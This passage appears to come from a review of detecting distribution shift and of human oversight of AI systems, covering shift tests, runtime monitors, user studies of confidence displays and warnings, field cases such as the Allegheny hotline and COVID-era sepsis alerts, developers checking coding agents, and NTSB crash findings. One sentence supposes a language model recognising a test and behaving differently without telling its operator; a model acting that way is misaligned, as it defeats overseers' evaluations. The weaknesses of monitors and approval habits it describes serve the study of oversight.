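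Comparing everyone with a fixed group from before the shift avoids this but undermines the guarantee. If the fixed group includes too few feverish patients, every later p-value is slightly wrong in the same way, and these small errors can add up to a false alarm over a long series of bets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a version of the test that subtracts a penalty for this uncertainty. According to *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, the penalty can reduce the test's ability to detect real shifts. That paper adjusts the expected distribution of the ranks instead.

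*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies stream tests to classifiers that screen prompts. The tests reuse a fixed group of 500 scores, and the paper calls its false-alarm guarantee nominal because it has no proof that the guarantee holds under this reuse. It checks false alarms on streams drawn from the same 500 scores, so the results can't show how the tests would respond to new but ordinary prompts.

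Stream tests that use only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs stays the same. *WATCH* (2025) presents tests that can detect one, along with a second test on the inputs that helps distinguish concept shift from an extreme change in the inputs. The hospital would still have to wait for its culture results before testing for concept shift.

### Monitors on robots and vehicles

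A runtime monitor checks a machine while it operates and can trigger a fallback, such as slowing down or asking a person to take over. The three checks that Dario and colleagues describe for runway cameras are an example.

The monitor has to finish its checks before the machine must act. Krumpl and colleagues found that PRISM added less than 1% to computing time when it processed images in batches of at least 16. This figure may not apply to a vehicle, which usually has to process each image as it arrives.

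False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At 30 frames per second, a detector that flags 5% of familiar frames raises an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. A designer could require ten flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm, which takes a third of a second. If the frames were independent, this would almost eliminate false alarms, since the chance of flagging ten familiar frames in a row would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

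But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a patch of low sun that causes one false alarm can cause ten in a row, and a stopped vehicle that looks familiar in one frame may look familiar in the next nine. The conformal guarantee has a similar problem because it assumes that, without a shift, the inputs could have arrived in any order, which isn't true of video even on an ordinary drive.

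The right fallback also depends on the machine. A warehouse robot can usually stop when its monitor flags an unfamiliar input, so a false alarm delays it by a few seconds. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, and a false alarm could make the pilot abandon a safe landing.

### Questions beyond what a language model knows

Unfamiliar text can be as hard to detect as unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was right on 96% of familiar examples. When detectors based on uncertainty scores were set to accept 95% of familiar examples, they also accepted over 95% of one unfamiliar collection of sentence pairs and over 92% of another. On the first collection, they did no better than flagging one example in 20 at random. But that collection used the same three labels as the training data, so some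 of the accepted answers may have been right.

An unfamiliar question is different from one the model can't answer. "What was this patient's temperature this morning?" is an ordinary question, but the model can't know the answer unless someone supplies the chart. A strangely worded question about a well-known drug may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to answer.

The probabilities of individual words are an uncertain guide to a model's doubt about the facts, because they also reflect doubt about the wording. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "5 mg", "five milligrams" or "a 5 mg dose". The entropy is 1.6 bits over the three wordings but zero over their meanings. A developer can allow for this by generating several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing.

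Like an ensemble, this method detects only disagreement, so it misses errors that all the answers share. If doctors changed the recommended dose after the model's training ended, all the answers may give the old one. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't avoid the problem, because its reply comes from the same outdated training.

A model can also register a change of setting without reporting it. The oracle in the experiment by Li and colleagues separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the existing detectors did, so the network's features held information those detectors missed. Similarly, a language model might recognise that a prompt looks like a test and respond differently, but its operator would know only if the model reported it or someone had built a detector for it.

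## Trials of warnings, uncertainty displays and training

Even an accurate detector helps a patient only if the nurse responds to it well. Researchers have tested several aids meant to improve people's responses, such as probabilities shown beside each answer, warnings that AI makes mistakes, and practice in finding its errors. An aid improves discrimination if people override the system more often when it is wrong and no more often when it is right. Some aids only make people trust or distrust everything the system produces.

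### Better discrimination or a change in trust

The table uses invented counts to show the difference. People make 500 decisions, each with two possible answers, and an AI gives them the right answer in 400 cases and the wrong one in 100. In the last column, a distribution shift makes the AI wrong half the time, but people still override the same share of its right answers, and the same share of its wrong answers, as before.

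| Effect of the aid | Overrides when the AI is wrong (of 100) | Overrides when the AI is right (of 400) | Correct decisions | Correct decisions after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 40 | 40 | 80% | 65% |
| More distrust | 60 | 88 | 74% | 69% |
| More trust | 20 | 12 | 82% | 59% |
| Better discrimination | 60 | 40 | 84% | 75% |

Aids that change trust shift only the criterion and leave d′ at about 1.0, the same as with no aid, while those that improve discrimination raise d′ to 1.5.

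Overall accuracy is a poor test of an aid. The aid that increases trust raises accuracy slightly before the shift, even though people catch half as many errors, but people using it do worst after the shift. Counting only the errors people catch is also misleading, because people who simply distrust the model more can score as well as people who are better at telling its correct outputs from its errors.

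### Probabilities beside each answer

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestions in order of likelihood and answered again. About half also saw the probability of each suggestion, as a number and a coloured bar. This group was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for people who saw only the ranking.

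The AI's top suggestion was right 59% of the time, so people could have gained the five points just by following the AI more often, without getting better at spotting its mistakes. In five photographs, the right answer was not among the AI's own suggestions, so the researchers added it to the list with a probability below 1%. Anyone guided by the probabilities would have avoided the right answer, and a confident error on an OOD input would mislead people in the same way.

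In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 135 people to classify distorted photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of three classifiers of differing quality. Some participants saw only the classifier's top label, while others saw all 16 possible labels shaded according to its confidence in each.

Showing a classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the classifier was better than people, and cut them by 23% when it was worse. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the better classifier and about 64% with the worse one. Showing confidence had no significant effect when the classifier was about as good as people.

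Showing the classifier's confidence also affected how often people changed their first answer. With the good classifier, it lowered the odds of a change by 30%, yet people were right more often, which suggests they were better at judging when to change. With the poor classifier, it raised the odds of a change by 56%.

The researchers had trained the two better classifiers, but not the poor one, on distorted images, so most of the test images were unlike the poor classifier's training data. Its confidence was also the least accurate guide to whether it was right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this confidence misled people, although their experiment can't separate the effect of misleading confidence from that of low accuracy. If they are right, a confidence display that normally helps could become harmful after a distribution shift.

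### A model that estimates where it is weak

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried giving people more specific information about a model's weaknesses. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and four had advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. One of these four saw only the advice, while the other three each saw one additional measure: the model's overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

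The researchers estimated the main model's accuracy for similar individuals by training a decision tree. The tree used a series of simple questions to sort people into groups for which the main model was more or less likely to be wrong.

The model was wrong about eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the confidence and accuracy figures were appropriately low for half of them and misleadingly high for the other half. The table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that participants followed the advice, compared with seeing the advice alone. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

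| Information added | Advice right | Advice wrong, figure low | Advice wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy (80%) | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Confidence in each answer | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Telling people the overall accuracy seems to have increased their trust in both right and wrong advice, although the increases for wrong advice were not statistically significant. The other two kinds of information helped people reject errors with low figures but made them more likely to accept errors with high ones. Across all errors, these effects roughly cancelled out.

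People still made slightly better decisions with this information, mainly because they accepted more correct advice. Those who saw confidence scores were right 82.5% of the time and those who saw accuracy for similar individuals 81.5%, compared with 79.0% for advice alone and 78.0% without AI. How often people followed wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of information.

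The benefit depends on how many of the model's errors come with low confidence. If people without confidence scores would follow 80% of both low-confidence and high-confidence errors, the measured effects of showing scores would change those rates to about 71% and 92%. If the two kinds of error were equally common, people would then catch about 19% of errors, compared with 20% without scores. If a distribution shift made the model confident in nine out of ten of its errors, they would catch only about 10%.

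The decision tree doesn't avoid this problem, because it learned from the same data as the main model. It puts every new person into one of its groups, even someone very unlike the people in that group. The accuracy it displays for "similar individuals" may then be a poor guide to the model's accuracy for that person.

### Explanations that people can check

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In one experiment, 80 people answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they rejected its wrong answers and chose the correct one.

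| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for all answers | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| An explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing people probabilities made them agree less often with the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones more often, by the same amount. This looks like a shift towards distrust, but with only 20 people per group it may be chance. Explanations written by the AI improved both measures, and people who had them were right more often than the AI, which scored 60%. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

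The results differed for visual puzzles, in which people looked for the missing panel in a pattern. Recovery from wrong answers was 16.2% with AI-written explanations and 37.5% with probabilities. The differences between the types of support were not statistically significant, and the explanations and probabilities came from different AI models. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, adding an explanation to the AI's answer barely changed accuracy (49.8% before and 48.8% after) but made people more confident.

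The difference may arise because readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, whereas a description of a complex pattern is harder to check. An explanation of a sepsis score might similarly help a nurse who could check its claims against the patient. But in the intensive-care experiment described earlier, notes highlighting relevant data did not protect people from misleading predictions.

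### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A general warning is cheaper than any of these displays, and an organisation can give one without knowing which cases are unfamiliar. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on such warnings. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. An AI classified 50 of 60 samples correctly but misclassified all ten that had one particular mix of cells. Its errors therefore shared a cause, as errors often do after a distribution shift.

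In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. The groups misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the samples on which the AI was wrong. They did equally well on the other samples, which suggests that the information helped students spot the AI's errors rather than making them distrust it in general. But the only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI's errors. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

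The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general message that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who read it misclassified about 17% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for those who did not read it.

The third experiment, with 243 people, used the same message, but the difference in error rates during AI assistance was much smaller (32% with the warning and 35% without) and not statistically significant. People who worked without the AI misclassified only 4% of the same samples, so most of the errors in the other groups came from following the AI.

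In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had the AI's help said they had detected errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the actual 17%. Yet they still often followed its wrong answers. An operator may likewise know that a model has become less reliable without applying that knowledge to the case in front of them.

The AI's influence also lasted after the researchers switched it off. Participants who had received no warning then misclassified 24% of the samples that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 15% of those who had read the warning and 6% of those who had never used the AI. Only the difference between 24% and 6% was significant. If a hospital switches off a model after a distribution shift, its staff may keep making some of the model's mistakes.

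### Practice with failures and forced engagement

Some researchers have tried to involve people more actively. *To Err Is AI!* lists earlier proposals, including lessons in how machine learning works, which Chiang and Yin studied in 2022, and cognitive forcing functions. These functions make people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded in 2021 that they can reduce over-reliance. To show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad, researchers also have to check that they don't reject more good advice.

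Giving an answer first can make people reluctant to change it. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues with 27 people, the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. This would protect people who have good reason to be confident, but it could lead overconfident people to reject good advice.

An experiment in *To Err Is AI!* tested a debugging exercise meant to teach people when to doubt an AI. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, answering before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two batches of ten reviews, three of the four groups did eight debugging exercises. In each, they judged whether the AI's advice was correct and adjusted the words it had highlighted as reasons, then got feedback.

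Among people who did the exercise, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They became less willing to take good advice and no better at resisting bad advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice 30% of the time, down from 38%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 61% of the time, compared with 64% before. The drop in accepting good advice was clearest in the group whose exercises began with the AI's mistakes, from 43% to 29%.

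Something other than the exercise may explain part of this change. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the overall changes in reliance were not. The changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between the four groups, one of which did ordinary reviews instead of exercises. The session took 51 minutes on average, so people may have become tired.

The choice of examples may also be a cause. The AI was wrong in half of the exercises, but in only a fifth of the reviews that people judged before and after them. Trainers can't easily avoid such a mismatch. If a model fails once in 1,000 cases, a realistic set of exercises would contain almost no failures, and a set with enough failures to learn from would make the model look much worse than it is.

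### Flags on unfamiliar images

A flag can direct attention to particular cases, which general warnings and training can't do. Harris, Capiola and colleagues compared two kinds of flagged error in a 2025 conference paper, *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*. In their study, 130 people supervised a model that labelled pictures of animals as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures and correct the labels. The model mislabelled five pictures per round and marked all five with a yellow border for low confidence. Every picture with a green border was labelled correctly.

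One group was given errors on cats and dogs, and the other was given errors on squirrels and other small mammals that the model had no label for. The second group rated their understanding of the model's workings higher (3.18 out of 5, compared with 2.85) and took slightly less time per correction, but they corrected fewer errors (an average of 4.25 out of 5, compared with 4.57).

Harris and colleagues suggest that people who understood the flags may have relied on them too much and paid less attention, but they also say the small difference could be spurious. Both groups had flags, so the experiment can't show whether flags are better than none. The experiments on outlier warnings described earlier compared having warnings with having none, and the warnings helped.

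The borders in this experiment were also perfectly reliable, unlike the flags from real detectors. Participants could have corrected every error by checking only the pictures with yellow borders. But some did not trust the borders, and one reported "checking all the pictures anyway".

#### When most flags are false

People may respond less to warnings after many false ones, which is often called the cry-wolf effect. Vicente and Matute's third experiment found no visible effect of this kind. For some participants, the AI's errors were false alarms, meaning that it reported disease in healthy samples. Participants followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, with no detectable difference between false alarms and missed cases.

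But in the versions with false alarms, 30 of the AI's 40 reports of disease were correct, so people had good reason to keep following them. Flags from a detector of rare failures would be correct far less often. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the detector flags 80% of wrong scores and 5% of correct ones, and that one score in 1,000 is wrong. On a ward that scores 20 patients a day, nurses would see about one flag a day, but only about one in 63 would mark a wrong score, or one every two months on average.

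Nurses who expect each flag to be false are right almost every time. If a shift in the data then raises the share of wrong scores to 50 in 1,000, flags rise to just under two a day and nearly half are real, but by then the nurses may have stopped checking them. An experiment with five rounds of 18 seconds is far too short to measure how months of false flags would affect nurses.

### Checking an agent's work

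People who supervise software agents have much more to check than a single label or score. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its standard interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, and screenshots.

The researchers built a new interface that also listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company each used both interfaces to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. Half the answers were wrong.

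When people correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the standard one. Accuracy rose only from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9% to 77.1%).

This small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from finding more errors. People rejected two correct answers with the standard interface and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

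Participants' confidence rose most when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 with the standard interface to 4.82 with the new one, while their confidence in the correct answers they accepted fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71. Low confidence was a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong when people used the standard interface, but with the new one they were about equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted. These averages come from a few judgements by 12 people, so a larger trial might find a different pattern.

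The green ticks may partly explain the false confidence. The researchers added them by hand to match the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly judged to be met still received a tick. The ticks looked like a separate check but added no evidence. One participant accepted an answer after deciding that "all the planning steps make sense to me".

In an earlier comparison of three designs, also with 12 people, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process. They often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process was reasonable. A plan can be sensible even when the agent has carried out one of its steps badly, so people who check only the plan will miss the error. Participants found the most errors with a list of requirements and assumptions, but it also took the longest to use.

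## Observation of deployed systems when conditions changed

The trials of aids lasted minutes or hours, and the researchers chose which errors people would encounter. In a working system, nobody plans the change in conditions, and staff may have relied on the model for months before it happens. Researchers then have to reconstruct from records what the model should have produced and what people did.

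### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" each report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending a social worker to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models produced it, one predicting whether a child would be placed outside the home and the other whether someone would report the child again. A placement score of 18 or more made the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

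Some time after the launch, the database queries that fed the models were found to be wrongly returning zeros for some items, including parts of a family's child-welfare history. In the training data, a zero meant that the family had no such record, but in use it could also mean that the query had failed. The fault therefore caused a distribution shift, although the families had not changed.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, treated the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score each report should have had, then compared it with the score the worker saw and the decision the worker made. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the scores shown were correct or nearly correct, but some errors were large enough to add or remove a mandatory flag.

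| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High-risk by the recalculated score, before the launch | 58% |
| High-risk by the recalculated score, after the launch | 71% |
| Shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

The jump from 58% to 71% came in the month of the launch, so workers were evidently using the tool. But they closed about a third of the reports marked as mandatory, and they did so more often when the mark was wrong. The 66% they did not close includes wrongly marked reports, so the rate for correctly marked ones must have been higher.

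Workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that should have been mandatory, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. But outside the top range, they investigated overrated reports about as often as correctly rated ones.

#### What the workers could see

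The workers had evidence that did not depend on the score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about later generations of operators.

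The workers seem to have corrected individual scores without discovering the fault behind them. The tool did not display the values it had used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying them might have helped workers spot the fault, but might also have led workers to trust that summary and stop opening the records.

The result is less certain because a false zero can only hide a record that exists, so the families whose scores were too low may have had long histories that any worker would notice. A fault that hid something less obvious might have misled more people.

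The recalculation also used some information that had changed since the call, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation prompted the change, the decision to investigate could partly explain a higher recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

A worker who ignored the score would also appear to correct it. The researchers could not reproduce the fault on reports from before the launch, so they could not compare how workers treated similar families with a wrong score and with no score. Given the overall change in decisions, workers probably did not ignore the tool in general, but they may have ignored it for some kinds of report.

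The outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. Among investigated reports with a score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underrated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the reports that workers closed.

An investigation that looks like a mistake when judged by the score may also have been right. The models never received the content of the call, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that workers had to weigh more than risk as the tool defined it. The 57% of wrongly marked reports that workers investigated therefore can't all be counted as errors.

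### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported sepsis alerts "at levels that felt untenable", according to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI then switched the alerts off. Wong and colleagues report that this happened between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

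Their figures for 24 hospitals show what nurses would have experienced in those weeks.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
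| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert started to rise a week before the number of alerts did, so someone tracking that share could have noticed the change before the nurses felt it. But the early rise had a harmless explanation, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the patients who stayed away were less likely to trigger alerts.

Cancelled operations can explain only part of the later rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The actual share was 21%, so the additional alerts must have come from patients who were sicker or whose illness produced different inputs to the model.

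If Michigan followed the average pattern, its staff acted within about two weeks after the number of alerts began to rise. They could act that quickly because every extra alert interrupted somebody, so they did not need to wait for patients' outcomes.

However, the nurses complained about the number of alerts, not their accuracy. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and more alerts may be appropriate when patients are very sick. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, co-written by the chair of Michigan's committee, describes the alerts as spurious but gives no error rates. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response to them for bacterial sepsis.

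Switching off the alerts also removed any that would have helped a patient with bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not compare patients' outcomes with and without the alerts, so the episode shows that staff recognised a change and acted on it, but not that they chose the best response. Alerting generally rose in the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones, a difference concealed by the average across all 24.

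### Changes that nobody complains about

If the pandemic had made sepsis alerts rarer instead of more common, the nurses' work would have been easier and they would have had little reason to complain.

A rise in false alerts can be hard to notice when most alerts are already false. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a model that, at the threshold its evaluators chose, raised six false alerts for every true one. If the number of false alerts doubled, a nurse who followed up 20 alerts would find between one and two true ones on average, instead of about three. But even without the increase, about one nurse in five would find at most one true alert in 20, so a nurse could easily mistake the change for bad luck.

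Some changes build up over years. Challen and colleagues cite a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. As the condition became less common, the models raised more false alarms, as expected from a prior probability shift.

People may have a better chance of noticing the cause of a shift than its effect on accuracy. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* lists causes that staff could watch for:

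- A routine update to the patient-record software can alter the definition of an input, much as the failed queries did in Allegheny County.
- A more sensitive blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, changes what a detectable result means.
- A city hospital that takes over rural practices starts to receive a different mix of patients.

The letter recommends that IT departments flag every change to systems that supply data to a model. When a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, it can also run the model silently at first, checking its predictions without showing them to clinicians. Clinicians who report a concern should hear back, so they know it was registered. The letter does not test how many shifts these recommendations would catch. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that developers have tested most clinical prediction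 models on past data and that the models' performance in live settings remains understudied.

The shifts that researchers can study are also unrepresentative. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that faults like the one in Allegheny County are not uncommon but that organisations seldom disclose them. The resulting record could be misleading. In an invented example of 100 shifts, 50 produce more alerts and 50 produce fewer. Staff notice 40 of the shifts that produce more alerts and five of those that produce fewer, and nobody finds the other 55. Someone who studied only the 45 known cases would conclude that staff always notice shifts, although they missed more than half.

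### Merchants who overruled a stocking tool

A business can measure the value of overrides more directly by following its software in some places and its staff in others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a car parts retailer. The retailer's software recommended which products to remove from which stores, and its merchants could keep them. For each product in the experiment, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest.

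The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

Growing products are usually newer, so the software probably had less sales history for them, and that history would have understated future demand. A merchant might know from customers or suppliers that demand was about to rise. This fits the idea that people add most where a model's data are least relevant. But Kesavan and Kushwaha grouped products by life-cycle stage, not by the amount of data behind each recommendation. A declining product's past sales are also a poor guide to its future, yet the merchants did worse than the software on those products.

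The merchants may not have recognised anything about the individual products. Every override kept a product that the software had marked for removal. A merchant who kept everything would tend to gain on products with growing demand and lose on the others, even without being able to tell the two groups apart. In signal detection terms, a fixed preference for keeping stock could produce the same pattern as sensitivity to the software's mistakes.

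In either case, the retailer could benefit from the result by allowing overrides for growing products and restricting them for mature ones. Like the moderators' keyword rules, this rule would set in advance where to trust the software. It would stop working if something unexpected happened to the mature products, because the merchants could no longer respond.

### How developers supervise coding agents

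Developers who use coding agents have far more output to check than a hotline worker with one score. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they check that output. Twelve used agents daily, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

The developers worked to prevent mistakes by writing standing instructions, barring agents from certain actions, agreeing on plans and dividing work into small tasks. They seldom watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

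Some developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things", including things nobody had asked for. Such signs are useful because a developer can see them without understanding the code. Watching for them resembles checking whether a system is still within its intended operating conditions, but it would not catch a plausible mistake made in the first minute.

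Most of the checking took place after the agent had finished. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used, and the right-hand column gives a situation in which each would fail.

| Shortcut | When it would fail |
|---|---|
| Judging the plan instead of the work | The agent departs from the plan or carries out a step badly |
| Treating passed tests as proof | The tests do not cover the fault |
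| Skimming the code, summaries and reasoning | The fault looks ordinary |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer doesn't know what a mistake would look like |

In the coding experiment described earlier, people who knew that the tests were incomplete still missed most of the defects that passed them. Several of the interviewed developers recognised that relying on tests instead of reading the code works only as well as the tests do. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they would never need to read the code. That would shift the problem to writing the tests, because somebody would still have to think of every condition the program might meet.

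The last shortcut is relying on the agent most where the developer is least able to judge its work. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This may have been reasonable, since an agent's training can include plenty of code in a language its user has never learned. Relying on the agent is riskier with a company's private code library, which may be absent from the agent's training and also unfamiliar to the developer.

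Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is better evidence when the agents tend to make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of tasks and their errors are unrelated, at most about 1% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. If half of each agent's errors are the same wrong answers the other gives, and they make the rest on different tasks, nearly 6% will be wrong.

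The developers used these shortcuts more for some work than for others. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Checking less when little is at stake can be sensible. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that the agents mostly had small tasks, which made it easier to get by without watching them. The same habits may work less well for longer tasks.

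#### Approvals and interruptions

Usage records cover many more people but contain less about their reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to act. The company cites this as evidence that approval can become a habit, in an announcement explaining why it made a more autonomous mode the default.

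The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that people approve without thinking. Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer who refuses all of those, and another 2% of requests for unrelated reasons such as a change of mind, would approve 97%. An inattentive reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, but would catch only about 3% of the harmful ones.

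An earlier Anthropic study tracked how users' habits changed with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share is over 40% after 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

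One interpretation is that experienced people stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. But if their turns are longer, the rise in interruptions may not mean that they interrupt more often per action. For example, interrupting 5% of 10-action turns is one interruption per 200 actions, while interrupting 9% of 20-action turns is one per 222. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the growth in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

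These figures don't show whether the interruptions were justified or whether people intervened more when an agent encountered unfamiliar work. A change in the approval rate could be more informative than its level. If harmful requests rose from 1% to 5%, the perfect reviewer's approval rate would fall from 97% to about 93%, while the inattentive reviewer's would not change.

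## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators study single events and can sometimes use recorders, camera images and interviews to reconstruct them to a fifth of a second. A reader can then work out which cues were available when a system encountered a situation beyond its limits, who could have used those cues, and how much time they had.

### Two Ford cars and the stationary vehicles ahead

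In two crashes eight days apart in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles on American motorways at night, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped motorways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency for transport accidents, investigated both crashes. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the cars were travelling at 74.7 mph in San Antonio, Texas, and 72.4 mph in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars' systems braked or steered before impact.

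#### Why the cars did not brake

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for no reason can endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when the camera and radar together indicate a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to react to a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed in the dark. American and European test programmes had checked such systems against stopped cars only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

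The Philadelphia car recorded the last two seconds before impact. It first tracked a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, it recorded no vehicle ahead, although the gap to the stationary car was closing from about 50 metres to 19. It registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, when emergency braking needs a 5. It requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late for anyone to respond.

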